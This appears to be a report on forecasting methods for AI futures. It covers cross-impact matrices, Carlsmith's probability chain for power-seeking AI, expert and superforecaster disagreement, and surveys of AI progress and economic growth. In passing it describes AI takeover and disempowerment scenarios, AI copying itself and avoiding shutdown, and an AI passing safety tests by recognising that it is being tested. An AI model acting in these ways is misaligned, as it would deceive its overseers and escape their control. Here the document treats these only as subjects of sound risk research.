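The absence of a consistent scenario can be informative. Suppose that frequent AI accidents lead to strict rules, strict rules make accidents rare, rare accidents lead governments to relax the rules, and loose rules make accidents frequent again. Each of the four combinations of accidents and rules creates pressure to change one of them, so none is stable. Repeated updating cycles through all four, which may be a realistic account of regulation over several decades. A scenario for 2040 would then need to specify where the world is in the cycle.

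*Stability of cross impact matrices* (2022) warns that indirect effects can substantially change which variables appear most important, and that a matrix may have no stable state. It recommends adding links between variables, on the assumption that the analyst missed some. That is sensible if the links are real, but an analyst who keeps adding links until the model becomes stable could remove a cycle that exists in the world.

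Probabilistic methods have a different difficulty with loops. It is reasonable to believe that an accident would make strict rules more likely and that strict rules would make an accident less likely. Conditional probabilities can't follow this pattern, because if A raises the probability of B, then B must also raise the probability of A. Experts asked for the probability of B if A happens often assume that A happens first, so their estimates for B given A and for A given B describe different sequences of events. This could explain the contradiction in Gordon's example.

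Putting dates on the events solves the problem. "An accident by 2028", "strict rules by 2030" and "an accident between 2031 and 2033" are three separate events, and the first can raise the probability of the second, which can lower the probability of the third. This requires more questions, because splitting three variables across three periods raises the number of pairs from three to 36.

Even a correct joint distribution doesn't show what a policy would do. Roponen and Salo give the example of a smoke alarm and a heat alarm, which tend to go off together although neither sets off the other. In the worked example, institutions are weak in 62% of fast takeoffs and 42% of slow ones. A government can't conclude from this that slowing AI down would make institutions stronger, because institutions that were already strong might have slowed the takeoff.

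### Measuring alignment difficulty and institutional competence

The worked example uses "hard alignment" and "weak institutions" as if everyone agreed on what they meant. Forecasters can measure takeoff speed as the number of years between two levels of ability, but the other two variables need definitions that let people with different views check the same outcome.

Kilian's rating worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, shows how hard it is to define levels that cover every possibility. Its levels for AI safety are that current techniques work on advanced AI, that new techniques are needed, and that every system needs custom techniques. They leave out a future in which no technique works. For international governance, the levels are a decline in collective action, a modest increase in norms and agreements, and a strong safety regime. A future in which governance stays as it is doesn't fit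 any of them.

The Finnish experts attached numerical limits to their descriptions where they could. The same approach might produce the following scales for AI, though the thresholds here are invented.

| Variable | Measure | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Extra development cost of passing a fixed set of outside safety tests | Under 10% | 10% to 100% | Over 100%, or no method works |
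| Institutional competence | Share of serious AI incidents with an effective fix within 90 days | Over 75% | 25% to 75% | Under 25% |

Forecasters can give a full probability distribution for a numerical measure and express a story's position in it as a percentile. If a story implies that safety would double the cost of development, and forecasters see a 20% chance of a higher cost, its alignment difficulty is at the 80th percentile. Both measures have weaknesses. An AI might pass the tests because it recognises that it is being tested, which would make alignment look easy when it is hard. Institutions that hide incidents would look more competent than those that report them.

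The two variables are also easy to confuse. Developers may lose control of an AI because alignment was hard or because they were careless. Measuring difficulty by such failures would overstate how often hard alignment and weak institutions occur together, and the error would carry into the cross-impact matrix. One remedy is to define difficulty as the chance of failure at a fixed level of safety effort, so that it doesn't depend on what companies choose to do. Scott Alexander's estimates of the chance that AIs would want to eliminate humanity have this form, since each assumes a particular level of safety effort.

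*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar approach to institutions. In this study, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years under two conditions. Under "Business as Usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The difference between the estimates shows how much experts think these efforts would help. But "pragmatic" can mean a voluntary code to one expert and compulsory testing to another, so a forecaster would need to specify the measures. To build a joint distribution, the forecaster would also need the probability that institutions will adopt them.

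### Expert ratings of AI scenarios

The best-known attempt to map combinations of AI variables is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which the journal *Futures* published in 2023. The researchers asked experts from the public and private sectors to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition in the framework of 15 million combinations described earlier. The experts were more uncertain about scenarios with a single powerful AI agent and more confident in a world with many agents. They were also increasingly concerned about alignment failures and AI that seeks influence.

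These ratings can't provide the joint distribution. To score a pair such as a fast takeoff and the current approach to AI, Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of its two conditions. In the worked example, averaging would give a fast takeoff with hard alignment a score of 45%, although its probability is 24%. The average can exceed the probability of the less likely condition, and treating a pair as more likely than one of its members is the conjunction fallacy. The average also doesn't show whether one condition makes the other more likely, because the experts rated each condition separately.

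The surveyed experts were told that they were not making predictions, and were asked to assume that AI would reach transformative abilities this century. The survey's likelihood bands were wide, and one ran from 11% to 40%. The ratings are a useful record of what experts found plausible before the recent advances in AI, and the framework remains a good list of variables.

A cross-impact study of the paper's variables would be a large job. The paper's combinations come from four variables with four conditions each and ten with three, which makes 46 conditions, one fewer than the 47 the paper states. Experts would have to judge 981 pairs of conditions from different variables, even if they judged each pair only once.

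No cross-impact study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated a joint distribution for takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and institutional competence. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted factors from the academic literature by impact and uncertainty, which helps in choosing variables but doesn't show how they interact. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), by Ross and Ross, uses AI to simulate the experts who fill in a CIB matrix. It then follows the resulting scenarios from 2025 to 2050, adding random shocks to test which are robust.

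Simulated experts could answer 981 questions without getting tired. They could also answer questions about three variables at once, which human panels rarely have time for, and those answers would narrow ranges like the one from 8.8% to 24%. But experts simulated by the same model share its training and probably many of its mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached their views independently.

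## Carlsmith's argument on power-seeking AI as a chain of probabilities

When the events in a story have a definite order, forecasters can estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiply the results, without needing a full cross-impact matrix.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies this method to a story in which people build very capable AI systems and permanently lose control of them. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

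### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

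| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
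| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | This loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability of about 5% applies to a class of scenarios rather than a single story, because the premises don't specify which company builds the systems or how the systems take power.

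Premise 3 represents the difficulty of alignment, but it also depends on institutions. Regulation, liability and fear of a public backlash make the premise less likely to hold because they make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy. Premises 4 and 5 mostly represent the institutional response. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35% chance of failing, partly because smaller accidents should serve as warnings and partly because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But some developers will be less careful than others, and the record on climate change suggests that countries will coordinate badly. Premise 5 fails if people contain the damage after it has become severe.

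None of the premises is specifically about takeoff speed. A fast takeoff would leave less time to learn from failures, so it mainly affects premises 4 and 5. To use the chain for a story with a fast takeoff, a forecaster would have to re-estimate the probabilities of those two premises under that assumption.

Carlsmith treated the 5% estimate as rough. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Expecting AI to arrive sooner probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because even setting premise 1 to 100% would raise the original product only to 7.9%.

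*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is not always the best way to express such uncertainty, which comes more from ignorance than from chance. If one face of a die certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A range like Carlsmith's 1% to 40% conveys this kind of uncertainty better than a single figure of 5%.

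### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, gave their own estimates. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, about the same premises and took the median of their final answers in May 2023.

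The last column of the table uses the superforecasters' figure for one premise and Carlsmith's figures for the other five. The reviewers' ranges exclude estimates from Nate Soares of MIRI, who combined several premises, and one answer on premise 6 that may rest on a misreading.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with the superforecasters' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
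| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, but their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be attractive to deploy, but were far more confident that people would prevent or contain the damage.

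Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' view, because he did not find their written arguments persuasive enough, their record on questions decades ahead is less proven, and premise 6 is partly a question of ethics. But removing premise 6 leaves Carlsmith's estimate at 5.4% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%, so ethics accounts for little of the disagreement.

Among the individual reviewers, Ben Garfinkel's six figures multiply to 0.4% and Daniel Kokotajlo's to 44%, more than 100 times as much. Their largest difference, over alignment difficulty, is a factor of five (15% against 75%). The rest comes from smaller differences, all in the same direction, which suggests that each reviewer's general outlook on AI may have influenced every answer. *Why They Disagree* (2025) also finds that optimists and pessimists differ mainly over causal mechanisms, and over whether developers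 can anticipate and control what AI does.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, gave APS systems a 25% chance of being feasible by 2070, and later wrote *Situational Awareness*, where he predicted AGI by 2027. In 2026, panels of experts and forecasters produced new probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' median was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

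The models' agreement is weak evidence, since Kauk thinks they probably repeat published polls and other training data. The question also has no deadline and covers more kinds of catastrophe than Carlsmith's. Because it covers only the outcome, we can't tell from the answers which of the six premises people now find more likely.

### The multiple-stage objection

Critics argue that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith lists three ways it could happen. When forecasters estimate a later premise, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones are true. They may avoid very high probabilities, so that every extra premise lowers the overall probability. And the outcome may happen even if one of the premises is false.

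An invented example shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and a catastrophe requires four steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in the careless world and a 30% chance in the careful one, so before any of them happens, each has a 60% chance overall.

| Step | Ignoring earlier steps | Given that earlier steps happened |
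|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% |
| All four | 13% | 33% |

Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next step more likely. A forecaster who gives every step 60% gets 13% for the whole chain, when the correct figure is 33%. One who conditions correctly on the earlier steps but never gives a probability above 80% gets 29%. If a catastrophe also happens by some other route in a tenth of the futures where the chain breaks, the total probability of catastrophe is 40%, about three times the first forecaster's answer.

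The same chain also helps forecasters find where they disagree, which is what its defenders value. Suppose another forecaster agrees about steps 1, 2 and 4 but gives step 3 only 10%, for a total of 4%. If the two forecasters compared just their totals, 33% and 4%, they would not know that their disagreement is entirely about step 3.

Some forecasters' answers fit the critics' account. Kokotajlo gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, although the product of medians can differ from the median of each person's product for purely mathematical reasons.

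As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers more futures than the original and should have a slightly higher probability, but Carlsmith's estimate was lower. The extra premises therefore don't seem to have lowered the original estimate, though this is a weak test because Carlsmith was already used to the longer version. In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that people can miss how many things must happen for a claim to be true when it isn't split up. This is the conjunction fallacy again, and splitting up the claim is the remedy.

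Soares raised a different problem, that a good outcome may also require a chain of successes. If humanity survives only by getting four things right, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, it has a 41% chance. Carlsmith also restated the premises in positive terms, but that doesn't answer Soares, because the restated version still treats one favorable outcome as enough for safety. A better check is to write one chain for catastrophe and a separate one for safety. If the results are 5% and 41%, neither chain covers more than half of all futures, and the forecaster has to decide how those end.

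### From a chain to a network

In the invented example, whether the world is careful or careless affects all four steps. A network can represent a common cause like this, but a chain cannot. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main disputes about catastrophic AI risk as a network, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

Each node in the network is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one node to another means information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes it. For example, whether advanced AI acts as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. That affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of a catastrophe.

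The network also contains several routes to the outcome. In one, an AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In another, people gradually lose control without anyone seizing power. The network includes two routes to safety as well, in which developers either align AI before deploying it or correct its faults as they go. A forecaster can therefore include futures in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false but a catastrophe still happens.

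The project planned to collect probabilities from experts and run the network many times with random draws, much as Gordon's program did with a cross-impact matrix. This takes far more judgements than a chain. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 32 conditional probabilities, while Carlsmith's whole argument needs six. The team concentrated on the map first and built an initial version of the software, so its work has shown more about how the disputes connect than about the size of the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a related approach, in which analysts write scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each.

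### Conditional trees and the value of information

A large network doesn't show which questions to investigate first. The Forecasting Research Institute report *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for the few near-term events that would most change people's forecasts of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. The interviews usually covered three successive dates, so the events formed a path. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions.

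To rank the questions, they used a measure called the value of information. Let U be the distant outcome and c the event in the question:

Value = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D measures how far a forecast moves when it changes from q to p:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A question's value is zero if its answer would leave the forecast unchanged. A question scores well if its answer would move the forecast a long way and neither answer is too unlikely. A question that settles the outcome completely has the highest possible value, and McCaslin and colleagues report the values of other questions as percentages of that maximum.

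*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that estimate to 6.2% if it occurred and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The question of whether the event will occur is valued by the size of each update, weighted by its probability, which gives 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or 0.029. This is about 5% of the maximum, 0.562, which the person would get from a question that settled whether the catastrophe will happen.

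One of the questions is whether what McCaslin and colleagues call an administrative disempowerment warning shot will happen by 2030. It counts as happening if AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters gave this an average probability of 16%. The table compares the value of six questions to superforecasters and to experts worried about AI, as a percentage of the maximum.

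| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| High investment in AI but little progress on safety by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
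| AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The Turing test question was popular on Metaculus. For questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular ones from forecasting platforms. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but with eight people, one unusual answer can greatly affect the result. The 3.6% for administrative disempowerment comes mostly from a single superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the others would barely have changed their forecasts if the event happened.

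McCaslin and colleagues also asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions: the first three in the table and one on whether pathogens that could cause extinction are becoming feasible. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%. It rose about elevenfold if all four events happened and fell to about a third if none did. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates roughly fourfold since the main survey. They may have done so because of events in the intervening months, but thinking through the scenarios may also have raised their estimates, which would fit the older experiments on imagining an outcome. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten questions open to public forecasts.

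### Why the disagreement persisted

The study of disagreement tested whether such questions could bring two opposed groups closer. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. In April and May 2023 they spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The research later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

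Over the course of the debate, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. The debate did not cause all of this small convergence. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited policymakers' and the public's new attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

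Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Their forecasts for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer should narrow the gap by only 1.2 points. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

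They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought that AI was less likely to develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better. The superforecasters responded to Carlsmith's argument in a similar way, accepting the early premises and doubting the later ones. The sceptics also expected slower change. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. But the two groups gave similar probabilities to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

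The sceptics also tended to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. This limits how much a chain like Carlsmith's can persuade them, however carefully its author conditions each step, but the chain can still show which demonstrations to look for. Evidence that AI is hard to align would change little for a superforecaster who already gives that premise 58%, while a serious failure that institutions could not contain would be directly relevant to the 5% they gave to disempowerment.

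## Expert forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Forecasters can also assign probabilities directly to a few written scenarios, then forecast outcomes such as economic growth under each one. Two recent surveys do this with the same three scenarios for the end of 2030. The first is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025), a white paper, covers its first three waves. The second survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked economists and other groups how AI will change the US economy.

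### The three scenarios and the samples

Each scenario is about a page long and describes what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
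| Programming | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need ordinary editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
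| Self-driving cars | Still limited to some places or conditions | Drive almost anywhere a person can | Also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

Respondents consider which scenario best matches the world overall, so each scenario represents a class of futures. Slow progress is the best match even if AI stops improving tomorrow, and rapid progress is the best match even if AI goes far beyond the rapid scenario. The three classes therefore cover every possible future without overlapping, unlike the UK's five scenarios. But the boundaries depend on how people weigh different abilities, so a world with superhuman AI programmers and clumsy robots could count as moderate or rapid.

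*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Karger and colleagues' final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers weighted the economists' answers because the sample had too many Europeans and junior researchers.

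### A share of the panel or a probability

In its first wave, LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. The institute then published these shares as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

The share of the panel expected to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Experts disagree even about the present, so someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 23%.

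A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked what share of its panelists would choose the rapid-progress scenario. It described the answer in a footnote as the probability that the panel would choose that scenario, but reported it in the text as the probability of rapid progress.

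In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. For a similar forecaster asked about the share, the best answer is about 35% if the scoring rule penalises squared errors, as the institute's does, and 20% if it penalises absolute errors. Few respondents probably worked this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

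The institute corrected the text, which now gives the 23% as an expected share of panelists. It also defended asking about the panel's votes, which anyone can count. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct question objectively. Ezra Karger, who works on both surveys, gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking this person what the other experts will say still produces a useful forecast that the institute can reward for accuracy. Karger also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

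These are good reasons to include a question about the panel, but the answers don't show what respondents believe about AI. A person who answers 50% might expect a reliable panel and be unsure about progress, or might think the panel will choose at random. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding questions about the panel that the institute can score.

Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. They told respondents to allow for uncertainty about both AI and the experts' verdict. The answers therefore depend partly on how far respondents trust the panel. Karger and colleagues also showed respondents the average answers from LEAP's first wave, which may have pulled the new answers towards those averages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the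 Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary for the public, describes the average economist's answer as a 14% chance of the rapid scenario. More precisely, it is the chance that a panel will find that scenario the closest of the three.

The critic who first noticed LEAP's error raised another objection in the comments under titotal's post. The slow scenario already includes robots that load dishwashers, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Presenting so much progress as the slow case might lead respondents to expect more. The objection is weaker for software, because METR found that by February 2026 AI could complete coding tasks of about 12 hours half the time, which is roughly what the slow scenario describes for 2030.

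### Why LEAP's experts gave rapid progress twice the probability

In February 2026, LEAP ran a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The table compares the median answers, which don't have to add up to 100%.

| Group | Slow, Karger and colleagues | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, Karger and colleagues | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts from industry and policy | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
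| All experts | 30% | 24% | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

Karger and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap, the composition of the samples and the timing. Economists made up 57% of the experts in their survey but only 23% of LEAP's. That difference can't be the main reason, because LEAP's economists also gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the other survey did. The kind of economist surveyed could still contribute to the gap, since LEAP recruited leading economists of AI, while most of those in the other survey study growth and technology more broadly.

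LEAP collected its answers between 9 February and 2 March 2026, while the other survey had been running since October, so experts who answered in the autumn had seen less of the recent progress. Separate evidence suggests that this timing matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that the same people gave in mid-2025 and spring 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but by only 0.07 among the public. The public also gave nearly the same probability of rapid progress in both surveys. Timing therefore probably accounts for part of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking the same people the same question twice.

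### Forecasts under each scenario

Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts under each scenario and for unconditional forecasts, which reflect everything the respondent believes. These are the economists' medians. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
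| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth of the richest 10% of households, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

A forecaster's unconditional forecast should equal the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. On average, the economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. With these weights, their conditional forecasts for 2025–2029 average 2.47%, close to their unconditional forecast of 2.5%. This check is approximate because it mixes means and medians.

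The economists expected rapid progress to make a surprisingly small difference to economic growth. They thought businesses would take years to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity, and that shortages of energy and chips would slow them down. AI experts expected more growth under rapid progress, with a median of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, but this is still far below the 30% some researchers have discussed. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts of past growth in the survey may have made respondents too cautious.

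The forecasts for 2050 are also harder to interpret than those for 2030, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's abilities by 2050 in all three scenarios, which would then differ mainly in when that happened.

Most of these conditional forecasts will never be scored, because the panel will choose only one scenario in 2030. This makes it hard to learn who is good at them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

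### How much of the uncertainty the scenarios explain

If a reader learned which scenario would come true, how much less uncertain would they be about growth? Karger and colleagues answered this with the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out the possibilities are. The law divides it into two parts:

V(Y) = E[V(Y|S)] + V(E[Y|S])

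Y is growth, S is the scenario, E is the average and V is the variance. The first term on the right is the variance that remains, on average, once the scenario is known. The second term is the variance that comes from differences between the scenarios' average growth rates.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Their example combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.

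| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

If both forecasters have equal weight, rapid progress has a 25% chance. A gives it four times the probability that B does, so A's growth forecast gets four times the weight in the rapid scenario. Average growth is then 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise. The variance between the scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or 5.39. The average variance within them is 0.66, so the scenarios explain 5.39 / 6.05, or 89%, of the total variance.

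Each part can be divided further into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. The last column of the table shows the result for the real experts' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

| Source of variance | Two forecasters | Real experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 79.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 15.5% |
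| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 5.1% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.4% |

For the real experts, the scenarios explain only about 5% of the variance in growth. Learning which scenario will happen would reduce the standard deviation of growth from about 1.50 percentage points to 1.46. Almost all of this 5% comes from each expert's own uncertainty about AI progress. Disagreement between experts about the probability of rapid progress contributes 0.4% of the total variance, compared with 15.5% for disagreement about growth in a given scenario.

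The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues conclude instead that people disagree mainly about the effects of a given rate of progress. Their result is even clearer for labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement about outcomes within the scenarios accounts for 51.5% of the variance and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities again accounts for 0.4%.

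The scenarios explain only 5% of the variance mainly because the experts expect AI to have a modest effect on growth. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth, so the variance between the scenarios is roughly 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, out of a total of 2.23. If they had given rapid progress the same 14% chance but expected it to add five points, the scenarios would have explained nearly 60% of the variance.

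A story can therefore look extreme on one variable and ordinary on another. Rapid AI progress is unlikely, but the economists' combined forecast for growth under it has a median of 3.4%. That is just below the 75th percentile of their unconditional forecast, so a story with rapid AI progress and 3.4% growth is not extreme on growth.

### Weaknesses in the calculation

Respondents gave only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each distribution. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each person's growth forecasts. This bell curve is symmetrical, so it can't represent someone who expects growth of about 3% but sees a small chance of 20%. They also capped extreme growth rates at 10% to stop a few forecasts from dominating the variance. The cap is reasonable for most economists, but it removes much of what distinguishes people who expect AI to cause explosive growth.

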